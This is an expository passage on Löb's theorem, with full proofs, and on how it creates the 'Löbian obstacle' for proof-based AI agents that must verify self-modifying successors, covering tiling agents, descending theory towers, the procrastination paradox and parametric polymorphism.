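Engineers can also deliberately build in the inner learner. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer" that solves a least-squares problem outright instead of taking gradient steps towards the solution. *MesaNet* (2025) develops this design in models of 400 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens. The layer approximates the solution iteratively, normally in 30 steps during training. Using somewhat fewer steps made the models' predictions only slightly worse, but using only five made them substantially worse.

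The code of a mesa-layer shows the form of the inner objective, but training determines which quantities the layer predicts and from what. Reading the code therefore does not fully reveal what the inner learner has learned to do.

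## What does Löb's theorem say, and why is it true?

A proof could settle questions that reading the code leaves open. But if A and B both reason in a formal theory T, the inductive step also requires A to trust B's proofs, including ones B hasn't found yet. The obvious way for A to justify this trust is to prove, in T, that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for sentences S that T can already prove.

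### The statement

Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and → for "if ..., then ...". The theorem is:

```
If  T ⊢ □φ → φ,  then  T ⊢ φ.
```

Both T ⊢ φ and □φ express that T proves φ, but we state T ⊢ φ from outside T, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear in T's own proofs. The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories whose axioms a computer can recognise, including the usual axioms of set theory.

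Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a mathematician tries to prove only that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. This looks much easier, because it seems to require some confidence in Peano arithmetic but no new ideas about primes. By Löb's theorem, however, if she can prove this implication in Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic also proves the conjecture.

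### Henkin's question

In 1931, Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability in a theory T, and showed that T cannot prove it if T is consistent. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that expresses its own provability in T, or leaves it undecided. The answer is hard to guess because the sentence seems to be about nothing except itself.

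Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability, and Henkin suggested simpler versions of Kreisel's two examples, as Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence*. The first formula is "x is the number t, or T proves sentence number x", where t is the number of the sentence that results from putting t in place of x. T proves this sentence immediately, because its first part becomes "t is the number t". The second formula is "x is not t, and T proves sentence number x", with t chosen in the same way, and T refutes the resulting sentence just as easily. If T is consistent, both formulas are true of exactly the sentences that T proves.

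In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to t" is a different proposition from "provable", even if both are true of the same sentences. He wanted the answer for the standard formula, "some number encodes a proof of sentence number x".

Löb (1955) proved in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* that Henkin's sentence H is provable in T. Since H is equivalent to □H in T, we have T ⊢ □H → H, and Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ H. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

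### The three derivability conditions

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ | If T proves a sentence, T also proves that it has a proof of that sentence. |
| D2 | T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | T proves that if it has proofs of "if φ, then χ" and of φ, it has a proof of χ. |
| D3 | T ⊢ □φ → □□φ | T proves that if it has a proof of φ, it has a proof that it has one. |

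D1 holds because a proof is a finite list that a computer can check, and T can reproduce the check as a calculation. D1 does not mean that T proves φ → □φ, which would amount to proving that every truth has a proof. D2 holds because joining the two proofs and adding χ as a last line gives a proof of χ. D3 requires T itself to prove the general fact behind D1, that a successful check can be turned into a proof. Most of the work in a complete treatment goes into such details, and *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) describes the verification for Peano arithmetic as relatively straightforward but laborious.

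Löb listed five conditions, four of them from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Halbach and Visser point out that his argument needs only these three. Kreisel got different answers because Löb's theorem does not apply to his second formula, which violates D2.

The theorem applies to any other notion that satisfies the conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the example of reading □ as "the agent knows that". Replacing "proves" with "knows" or "has verified" therefore avoids the theorem only if at least one of the proof's requirements also fails. Some logics drop a condition to avoid it.

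### A sentence about its own provability

The proof also needs a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel found a way to build such self-referential sentences out of ordinary arithmetic.

Every formula has a number, and □φ is shorthand for Prov(n), where n is the number of φ. Let s(k, m) be the number of the formula that results from taking formula number k and replacing the variable a throughout with the number m. This is a mechanical calculation, so T can express it. Now write down the first formula below, call its number f, and replace a with f to get the second:

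```
Prov(s(a, a)) → φ          (this formula has number f)
Prov(s(f, f)) → φ          (this formula has number s(f, f))
```

The second formula's number is s(f, f) by the definition of s, and the same number appears inside the formula. The second formula is therefore the ψ we want, so T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), where ↔ means "if and only if".

### The proof

The argument below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with the steps spelled out. The reason for each line is on the right.

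```
 1.  T ⊢ □φ → φ                        assumption
 2.  T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)                  construction of ψ
 3.  T ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ)                  one half of line 2
 4.  T ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ))               line 3 and D1
 5.  T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ)                line 4 and D2
 6.  T ⊢ □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ)        D2
 7.  T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)               lines 5 and 6
 8.  T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ                      D3
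 9.  T ⊢ □ψ → □φ                       lines 7 and 8
10.  T ⊢ □ψ → φ                        lines 9 and 1
11.  T ⊢ ψ                             line 10 and the other half of line 2
12.  T ⊢ □ψ                            line 11 and D1
13.  T ⊢ φ                             lines 10 and 12
```

Lines 2 to 9 show, without using the assumption, that a proof of ψ could be turned into a proof of φ, whatever φ is. Suppose we had a proof of ψ. Since ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, we could prove □ψ → φ. And since the proof of ψ can be checked within T, we could prove □ψ as well. Together these would give us a proof of φ.

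Line 10 uses the assumption. By line 9, if T proves ψ, then T proves φ, and by the assumption, φ then holds. Line 10 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 2, so T proves ψ. This meets the condition in line 10, so φ follows.

### Curry's paradox

The same reasoning gives a paradox in ordinary language, using the sentence "If this sentence is true, then every parcel arrives on time." Suppose the sentence is true. Then, if it is true, every parcel arrives on time, and since we are supposing it is true, every parcel does. We have shown that if the sentence is true, every parcel arrives on time. But this conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and every parcel arrives on time.

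Any other claim about the world could replace the one about parcels. The logician Haskell Curry published a paradox of this kind in 1942, now called Curry's paradox. Löb included a version at the end of his paper and observed that, unlike "this sentence is false", it does not use negation.

The sentence about parcels has the same form as ψ, with "is true" in place of "T proves". In ordinary language, we infer φ from "it is true that φ" without any further assumption. The corresponding step in T, from □φ to φ, requires that T prove □φ → φ, which is why the theorem has to assume it. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, the argument would show that T proves every φ, including 0 = 1.

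### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be the sentence "0 = 1". T proves that this is false, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. In symbols, with ¬ for "not", the sentence ¬□(0 = 1) expresses that T is consistent. Suppose T could prove it:

```
T ⊢ ¬□(0 = 1)               supposition
T ⊢ □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1        a false condition implies anything
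T ⊢ 0 = 1                   Löb's theorem
```

So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. With this choice of φ, the sentence ψ is equivalent to ¬□ψ, so it is the sentence Gödel used in 1931. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) presents Löb's theorem as a straightforward extension of Gödel's argument.

Halbach and Visser quote a 1933 remark by Gödel that no consistent theory T containing arithmetic can prove □φ → φ for every φ, because the instance for a false equation would give a proof of T's consistency. Löb later showed that T cannot prove □φ → φ for any φ that it does not prove.

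Gödel's theorem can be proved without Löb's, so it gives a second, non-circular way to see why Löb's is true. Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that T has no proof of φ. But if T has no proof of φ, adding ¬φ to T cannot produce a contradiction. This reasoning can be carried out within the enlarged theory, which therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. T therefore contradicts ¬φ, which means that T proves φ.

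### What T can prove about its own reliability

The *reflection schema* of T is the collection of all sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ. It is the natural way to express in T's own language that T is sound. (A single sentence "everything T proves is true" would need a formula for truth, and arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for all its sentences.) Löb's theorem settles which instances T can prove:

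```
T ⊢ □φ → φ   if and only if   T ⊢ φ
```

The right-to-left direction is trivial, because if T proves φ, it also proves every conditional that ends in φ. The left-to-right direction is Löb's theorem. Suppose φ is the claim that a certain delivery planner is reliable, meaning that it never promises a time that no van can meet. T can prove "if T proves that the planner is reliable, then it is reliable" only if T proves that the planner is reliable. So we can't first prove in T that its proofs about planners are trustworthy, and prove that particular planners are reliable later.

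If T is consistent, it also cannot prove of any sentence φ that φ is unprovable in T. Suppose T proved ¬□φ. Then T would prove □φ → φ, which follows from ¬□φ by propositional logic. T would therefore prove φ by Löb's theorem and □φ by D1, so it would be inconsistent.

T can even prove Löb's theorem about itself:

```
T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ
```

To see why, we apply Löb's theorem to this sentence, which we call λ, by showing that T ⊢ □λ → λ. Working inside T, we suppose □λ and □(□φ → φ). By D3, the second supposition gives □□(□φ → φ). Together with □λ, D2 then gives □□φ. Applying D2 again with the second supposition gives □φ. Hence T ⊢ □λ → λ, and T ⊢ λ follows by Löb's theorem.

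The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result that limits the hope of replacing the reflection schema with another general principle that T can prove about its own proofs. The result concerns a system whose axioms are the displayed principle, D2 and the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not", and whose rules of inference are D1 and the step from "if φ, then χ" and φ to χ. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that this system yields every general law that Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability in these terms, and the reflection schema is not one of them.

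### Common misreadings

Löb's theorem is compatible with T being sound, and if T is sound, every instance of the reflection schema is true. When T proves φ, φ is true, and when it doesn't, □φ is false, so □φ → φ holds either way. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* says that Peano arithmetic fails to prove sentences that would greatly increase our confidence in it, even though on our ordinary understanding they are all true. The instances that a sound T cannot prove are true because T has no proof of φ, a fact that T cannot prove.

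Another mistake is to read the theorem as

```
T ⊢ (□φ → φ) → φ
```

Löb's theorem requires T to *prove* the reflection instance □φ → φ; it is not enough for the instance to be true. T does not in general prove (□φ → φ) → φ. For example, if φ is "0 = 1" and T is sound, then □φ → φ is true and φ is false, so (□φ → φ) → φ is false and T does not prove it.

Someone outside T can still know that T is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* says that the theorems concern what a particular system can derive, and that many theories have consistency proofs that mathematicians accept. For example, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is sound by constructing the ordinary numbers, then showing that the axioms are true of them and that the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood. This proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, and set theory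 cannot prove its own soundness either. Still, if A reasons only in T, the developers may have good reasons to trust A's proofs, even though A cannot turn those reasons into a proof in T.

Löb's theorem also does not prevent T from proving that particular systems are safe. If a planner chooses from a table of 500 routes, a proof in T can go through the entries one by one. If a program accepts infinitely many inputs, a proof by induction may cover them all. Such proofs can be hard to find, and Rice's theorem, a separate result, implies that no general method can correctly decide whether every program is safe. But when T proves that a system is safe, it also proves the corresponding reflection instance.

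B can also give A a proof to check. If every line is correct, A has its own proof of the conclusion in T and does not need the reflection schema. The schema matters when A has to rely on proofs it has not seen, for example when it must approve B before B starts work.

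## Why can a proof-based agent not approve an equally strong successor?

Building B is an action, so if A acts only on proof, it needs a proof about B before building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied what such a proof would have to contain in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They wanted agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others like themselves, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design for such agents met obstacles from Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

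### The model

An agent in this model has a goal, a formal theory T and a set of possible actions. T includes a description of the agent's surroundings, so T can express what would happen if the agent took a given action. Write Safe(a) for "taking action a either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters to it". The agent follows one rule:

```
Take action a only after finding a proof in T of Safe(a).
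```

If A finds no proof, it does nothing. Suppose A plans deliveries, and its goal is for every parcel to arrive by the promised time. A can prove from the vans' timetable that promising a certain parcel for Tuesday is safe. Let z be the action of promising delivery within five minutes to an address an hour away. T proves by simple arithmetic that z is not safe.

B has the same goal, theory and rule as A, but a much better method of searching for proofs. A and B are equally strong in the sense that matters here, because the same sentences have proofs in the theory they share. B can still be far cleverer, since it may find in a second a proof that would take A a year.

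### The missing line

A may build B only after proving Safe(build B). The natural proof has four lines:

```
1.  T ⊢ for every a: if B does a, then □Safe(a)     from B's code
2.  T ⊢ for every a: □Safe(a) → Safe(a)             needed
3.  T ⊢ for every a: if B does a, then Safe(a)      lines 1 and 2
4.  T ⊢ Safe(build B)                               line 3
```

Line 1 is ordinary program verification. A reads B's code and sees that B sends out a command only after its proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 4 follows from line 3 if B affects the world only through its actions. Line 1 establishes only that a proof of Safe(a) exists, while line 3 is about what happens to the parcels. A doesn't have B's proofs, most of which B hasn't found yet, so it needs line 2 to get from line 1 to line 3.

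Line 2 is the reflection schema for safety claims, gathered into one sentence about all actions. Löb's theorem applies to it as follows:

```
T ⊢ □(every action is safe) → for every a: □Safe(a)
T ⊢ □(every action is safe) → every action is safe       by line 2
T ⊢ every action is safe                                 Löb's theorem
```

The first of these holds because a proof about all actions yields a proof about each one. So if T proves line 2, it also proves that every action is safe, including z. But T proves that z is not safe, so it cannot prove line 2 if it is consistent, a limitation called the *Löbian obstacle*.

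The problem arises in the instance of line 2 for z. A knows that z is a bad idea, but to be sure that B won't do z, A also has to know that B will never find a proof in T that z is safe. Such a proof would make T inconsistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

For some successors, A cannot reach line 3 even by an argument that avoids line 2. Suppose B takes suggestions from outside and carries out any action that arrives with a valid proof of its safety. A doesn't know which suggestions will arrive, so its argument has to cover them all, including an action z that T proves is unsafe. T can verify from B's code that if T also had a proof that z is safe, B would do z when given that proof. If T proved line 3 as well, it would follow in T that □Safe(z) → Safe(z). Since T proves that z is not safe, T would then prove ¬□Safe(z), that there is no proof of Safe(z). But a consistent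 theory never proves that anything is unprovable in it, so if T is consistent, no argument in T can show that this B is safe.

The obstacle makes A overcautious but not dangerous. A declines to build B even when B would be safe, and it declines small changes as readily as large ones. If B were a copy of A with a slightly faster proof search, A would still need line 2.

### The same gap with uncertain outcomes

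Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents have to prove that an action is safe, which is hard in an unpredictable environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap for an agent that weighs uncertain outcomes. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

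Suppose the suggester proposes installing a new agent of the same design. To approve this, the agent must prove that the action installs the new agent and that the new agent's fallback is at least as good as its own. It must also prove a version of line 2 with "at least as good as the new fallback" in place of "safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that *every* action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst policy available.

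The developers can easily justify the first agent to themselves. The agent departs from its fallback only when T proves that this is no worse, and the developers believe that what T proves is true, so they conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to justify its successor by the same argument. It can't, because the argument assumes that T is sound, which the developers accept from outside T but the agent cannot prove within T.

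One could give the agent line 2 as an axiom. The forum post *AI reflection problem* describes the general schema, "if a sentence is provable, it is true", as the naive way to express an AI's confidence in its own prover. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can construct a theory that extends set theory and contains this schema about itself, but the theory is inconsistent. It proves every sentence, including that z is safe, so an agent using it could justify anything. An agent with this much trust in its future self can also put off an important task forever, which is known as the procrastination paradox.

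The model treats an agent's later self as part of the world that the agent's action affects, so leaving its own code unchanged is also a choice of successor. If the agent had to prove that this choice was good, it would need to trust its own later proofs, and it would face the Löbian obstacle even if it built no new agent. The fallback policy avoids this because it doesn't require a proof.

### Successors that A can work out in advance

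A does not need line 2 if it can calculate what B will do. Suppose B chooses a route each morning based on a weather report, which is always "dry", "rain" or "snow". A can run B on all three reports and see which routes it picks. If T proves that each route is safe, A has line 3 directly. A has then found its own proof for every action B could take, so it doesn't matter that B chose the routes by searching for proofs in T.

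This works in principle whenever B has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes its calculation. Fallenstein and Soares assume finitely many observations, so their agent could in theory go through them all. But if each observation is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible ones. Even if A had time to go through them, it would gain little from building B, because it would already have done all of B's thinking.

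Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that, in general, if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of agents smarter than they are. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about such agents abstractly, without working out in advance everything they would do.

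Lines 1 to 4 are an example of Vingean reflection, because they state a condition that all of B's actions meet without mentioning any particular action. People often judge experts the same way. A company can have good reasons to trust a tax lawyer without being able to predict her advice, for instance because she advises only what she can support from the law. But the company then assumes that her arguments are good, and A can't justify the same assumption about B.

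Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Existing program verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general has much more freedom to invent strategies, so verifying its behaviour would be a different kind of problem. A's ability to verify simple programs is therefore little evidence that it could approve a successor like the general.

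The obstacle arises even if B is an exact copy of A that will face situations A hasn't seen. A could work out the copy's decision in any one of these situations, but it has to approve the copy before it knows which ones will occur.

### Trusting weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so A could build a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Start with a trusted theory T0, such as Peano arithmetic, and write □ₙ for provability in Tn. Each later theory is the one before it plus trust in the one before it:

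```
T(n+1)  =  Tn  plus, for every formula φ,
           the axiom   for every k: □ₙφ(k) → φ(k)
```

If Tn is sound, the axioms added to form T(n+1) are true, so T(n+1) is also sound. The whole series is sound if T0 is. Löb's theorem does not apply to the added axioms because it concerns what a theory can prove about the soundness of its own proofs, and the axioms added in T(n+1) concern only proofs in Tn.

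Suppose A uses T3. It considers a successor that acts only on proofs in T2, and the four lines now go through:

```
1.  T3 ⊢ for every a: if B does a, then □₂Safe(a)     from B's code
2.  T3 ⊢ for every a: □₂Safe(a) → Safe(a)             axiom of T3
3.  T3 ⊢ for every a: if B does a, then Safe(a)       lines 1 and 2
4.  T3 ⊢ Safe(build B)                                line 3
```

So A builds B. When B wants a successor of its own, it can use the same argument for an agent that acts on proofs in T1. A didn't need to examine that agent, because building it is one of B's actions and line 3 covers them all. The T1 agent can build one that uses T0, and there the series stops:

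| Agent's theory | Theories whose proofs it can trust | Proof-based successor it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | T2, T1, T0 | one that uses T2 or weaker |
| T2 | T1, T0 | one that uses T1 or weaker |
| T1 | T0 | one that uses T0 |
| T0 | none in the series | none in the series |

The T0 agent can still plan deliveries and build programs whose actions it can check directly, but it can't use this argument to build another agent that acts on proofs in T0. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts at T7 and can rewrite itself seven times, a result they call not particularly satisfactory. An agent that improved itself every day would use up those seven rewrites in a week.

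Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. Let Tω be the theory that contains all the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent that uses Tω can trust proofs in each of these theories, so it can give its successor any Tn, such as T1000000. But once it chooses one, only finitely many steps remain. Logicians can continue the series beyond Tω by numbering the theories with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones. The chain of successors still ends, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

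At each step, the successor also loses the ability to prove some theorems. Goodstein's theorem is a standard example. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is rewritten in powers of 3, every 3 is changed to a 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 the number of terms before zero has over 100 million digits. The theorem is that the sequence reaches zero from any starting number. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular starting number, but not for all of them together.

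If T0 is Peano arithmetic, T1 can prove Goodstein's theorem. T0 proves that, for each starting number, it has a proof that the Goodstein sequence ends, and T1 includes the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true. So a T1 agent could show that a program which computes these sequences always finishes, while its T0 successor could not. Losing this theorem would rarely matter to an agent that plans deliveries. But with this method each generation can prove fewer theorems than the last, which works against a designer's hope that each will be more capable.

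In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky summed up the difficulty by saying that, roughly, mathematical systems can prove only weaker systems sound. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a case of this in software. They used HOL4, a program for writing proofs that a computer checks, and described its logic, HOL, inside HOL itself. By adding an assumption about very large infinite sets, they could prove a statement from the fact that the inner copy of HOL proves it. The added assumption makes the outer system stronger than the inner one, as T1 is stronger than T0. Their work shows that a computer can check this kind of trust in detail, but it doesn't provide a way to justify that trust using HOL alone.

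### Proving the hereditary property

So far, A has had a goal and has judged actions by it. The tower asks for something slightly different, that A has H, meaning that A and all its descendants have P. A careful builder might therefore follow this rule:

```
Build y only after finding a proof in T of H(y).
```

If T is sound and A itself has P, a builder that follows this rule has H. Whatever it builds has H, because T proves only truths, so all its descendants have P. This argument covers every generation at once. The developers can use it if they believe that T is sound. To give the argument inside T, we need these lines:

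```
1.  T ⊢ A has P                                    from a study of A
2.  T ⊢ for every y: if A builds y, then □H(y)     from A's rule
3.  T ⊢ for every y: □H(y) → H(y)                  needed
4.  T ⊢ for every y: if A builds y, then H(y)      lines 2 and 3
5.  T ⊢ H(A)                                       lines 1 and 4
```

Line 3 is the reflection schema for H. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T proves that every system has H. That claim is false if any system lacks P, as does the program in the earlier delivery example that learned to quote delivery times no van could meet, which we call D.

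If A builds anything that comes with a valid proof of H, the reasoning about z applies to D. If T proved H(A), it would also prove that A never builds D, and therefore that T contains no proof of H(D). A consistent theory cannot prove this, so T cannot prove H(A).

T can still come close. Suppose P is the earlier claim that a system never produces a forbidden output. If y lacks H, there is a finite line of systems from y to one that produces a forbidden output, and T can confirm this by calculation. If A nevertheless built y, T would prove both H(y) and its negation. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves

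```
if T is consistent, then A has H
```

The only thing missing is the consistency of T, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents T from proving. The developers probably already believed that T was consistent, or they would not have chosen it.

The same obstacle prevents A from building another general-purpose builder with the same rule and the same T. A's rule requires a proof in T that the new builder has H before A can build it, and there is no such proof, for the same reason that there was none for A. A can still build a program that only makes copies of itself, or a planner that chooses from a fixed list, if T can prove directly that these have H.

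*Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for research partners, defines a set of properties as *tiling* if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that self-modification won't change those properties. One natural candidate, "has P, and builds only what T proves to have H", fails to tile because a builder with this property can't approve a successor that also has it. This limits which systems the builder can build, but all of them still have P if T is sound.

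### One series climbs and the other descends

Each new generation of systems adds another property to the tower, while the theories go the other way. If the first builder uses T3, the next has to use T2, then T1, then T0. It's tempting to think that the infinite height of the tower causes the descent, but the obstacle is already there at the first step. Suppose a builder requires only that T prove P of whatever it builds. To prove Pmeta of this builder by the obvious route, T needs

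```
for every y: □P(y) → P(y)
```

This is the reflection schema for P, which Löb's theorem blocks just as it blocks the schema for H. Developers who cared about only one generation of successors would therefore face the same problem, so replacing the tower with H adds no new logical obstacle.

With the descending theories, one step up in strength is enough to verify the whole tower. Suppose a builder has P and builds y only when T0 proves H(y). T1 proves that whatever T0 proves is true, so if T1 can also prove that the builder has P, it can prove that the builder has H. All the builder's descendants then have P. A builder that uses T1 can approve this builder, one that uses T2 can approve the one that uses T1, and so on.

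The guarantee of P therefore still holds after the line reaches T0. The builder with T0 can start an endless line of copies, all of which will have P. But the line eventually runs out of successors that can invent and approve new kinds of successor. If a company needed only three generations of inventive builders, it could start at T3 and lose only some of the theorems it wanted. The method could not provide an endless series of inventive builders, however strong the starting theory.

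The company also has to approve the first builder. A proof that the T3 builder has H would come from T4, so someone would have to trust T4. People who believe that T0 is sound have good reason to accept T1, since its new axioms only express that belief for one formula at a time. The same reasoning leads them from T1 to T2, and so on up to T4. An agent that acts only on proofs in T0 can't take even the first step.

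### What the obstacle depends on

The result depends on A requiring proof before it acts. No current language model works like this. Fallenstein and Soares agree that it isn't realistic for an agent to reason about the physical world by formal logic. But they argue that formal logic is suited to reasoning about a successor's source code, and that an AI seeking very high confidence in some property of that code would probably use it. They also expected similar problems to appear in systems that don't use proofs. Soares and Fallenstein add that engineers already use formal methods when they need extreme reliability, as for autopilot software.

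Researchers also had a practical reason to study tiling in formal logic first. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, they did so because logic had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still describes Löb's theorem as a serious obstacle for logical agents, and turns instead to agents that maximise expected utility. Whether an agent that reasons with probabilities avoids the obstacle is a separate question. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from selecting its successors by running tests, but the tests don't establish the "never" in P either.

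The second premise is that B's theory is the same as A's or stronger. A stronger theory doesn't avoid the problem, because if it proves everything that T proves, and T can verify this, then trusting B's proofs would include trusting T's own, and Löb's theorem applies again. People usually hope that later versions of a self-improving system will know more than earlier ones, but if that knowledge includes new axioms, A has even less chance of approving those versions by proof. Some later constructions do let the sequence of theories continue indefinitely, for instance by giving T a limited form of trust in its successors, but they have other drawbacks.

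The problem also arises only if A cannot foresee B's actions and must approve B before they happen. A does not need to trust B in general if it can check each of B's proofs before the action is taken. The agent designed by Fallenstein and Soares does this with its suggester, however clever the suggester is. But A must then stay in place to check every decision. This may be acceptable for a planner that proposes a few routes a day, but it would not work for a successor that acts far away, too quickly for A to check its proofs, or after A has been switched off to make room for it.

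## Which changes to the logic avoid the obstacle, and at what cost?

A builder A that acts only on proof can approve B only if it can infer "this action is safe" from "B has a proof that this action is safe". No consistent theory can justify that inference for all of its own proofs. The proposals below weaken the inference, replace provability with another notion, or give up some of the arithmetic that Löb's theorem depends on. The difficulty is letting A trust B enough to hand over work, but not so much that the work never gets done.

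### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too freely can put off a task forever, which is called the procrastination paradox. Suppose someone must press a button at least once, on any day, and a new agent comes on duty each morning. All the agents reason in the same theory T and accept that whatever T proves is true. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

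Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or leave it. If Tuesday's agent leaves it, that agent will have proved that a later one presses the button, and Monday's agent trusts that whatever T proves is true. Monday's agent concludes that a later agent will press the button in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

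With only ten agents, the tenth would have nobody to leave the button to and would press it, so the other nine would be right to leave it. The reasoning fails only when the sequence of agents is infinite, because each agent's proof then relies on a later agent's proof and none relies on an actual press.

The agents make this mistake without using a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a theory with this much self-trust is inconsistent and so proves everything, but the agents would make the same mistake even if something prevented them from drawing any conclusions from 0 = 1. The paradox is therefore a separate reason for caution. If T were sound, a proof that a later agent will press the button would mean that one does, and since none does, no sound theory can support the agents' reasoning.

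The goal here is for the button to be pressed eventually. Property P is a claim that something never happens, and it needs only a consistent theory. A change to the logic might therefore let a builder pass P on to its successor without ensuring that the button is ever pressed.

### Counting the steps that remain

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents includes a construction called parametric polymorphism, a term from programming for code that works with many types of data. It adds to the theory a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. The new theory, Tκ, has a weakened form of trust in its own proofs. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

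```
if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)
```

These axioms are true whatever number κ is. If κ is 0, their condition fails and they hold trivially. If κ is 1, they require that everything Tκ proves be true when κ is 0. This requirement is met because the axioms are all true when κ is 0. The same argument then works for 2, 3 and every later number.

The agents' goal has to mention κ as well. Let Safe(k, a) mean that if the agent takes action a now, nothing unacceptable happens for k steps, counting a as the first. Each agent acts only after proving Safe(κ, a) in Tκ. A can then approve B as follows:

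```
1.  if B does b, then Tκ proves Safe(κ, b)          from B's code
2.  if κ > 0 and B does b, then Safe(κ − 1, b)      line 1 and the new axiom
3.  Safe(κ, build B)                                line 2 and the step

spent building B
```

If κ is 0, line 3 is trivially true. Otherwise, building B takes one harmless step, and B's action is safe for the remaining κ − 1. B can use the same argument to approve C, with the same theory and rule, so the sequence of agents can continue indefinitely. Since Tκ is sound for every value of κ, people outside the system can conclude that A's action is safe for any number of steps, but A itself can conclude only that it is safe for κ steps.

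A also can't prove that κ is more than 0, so it can't prove that its guarantee covers any steps. If the developers added κ > 0 as an axiom, Tκ would prove "if Tκ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because the formula 0 = 1 doesn't mention κ. By Löb's theorem, Tκ would then be inconsistent.

The lost step also limits what A can conclude from B's proofs. If B is only an assistant, and reports that it has a proof of Safe(κ, a) without showing it, A can infer only Safe(κ − 1, a), which is one step short of what A's rule requires. In the button example, if B proves that a later agent will press the button, A can conclude only that this is true if κ > 0. That isn't enough for A to leave the button, so A presses it itself. This avoids procrastination, but it also means that A can't delegate such a task even to a reliable successor.

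### A descent with no last step

With the weaker theories described earlier, an agent that starts at T3 can hand over to T2, T1 and T0, and then the line stops. If the agents' goal is a "never" claim, it would not have to stop if there were an endless sequence of theories U0, U1, U2, ..., each of which proved the next one consistent. One such sequence is:

```
Un  =  Peano arithmetic plus the axiom
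       if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in set theory,
       then U(n+1) is consistent
```

If the usual set theory is consistent, Un can check the numbers up to n one at a time, find no contradiction, and conclude that U(n+1) is consistent. For "never" claims, an agent that uses U0 can therefore approve one that uses U1, which can approve one that uses U2, and so on without end. Every theory in the sequence contains Peano arithmetic, so no generation falls below that strength. The hereditary property H is also a "never" claim, provided that running the systems would eventually reveal everything they build, so A can require a proof of H before it builds anything.

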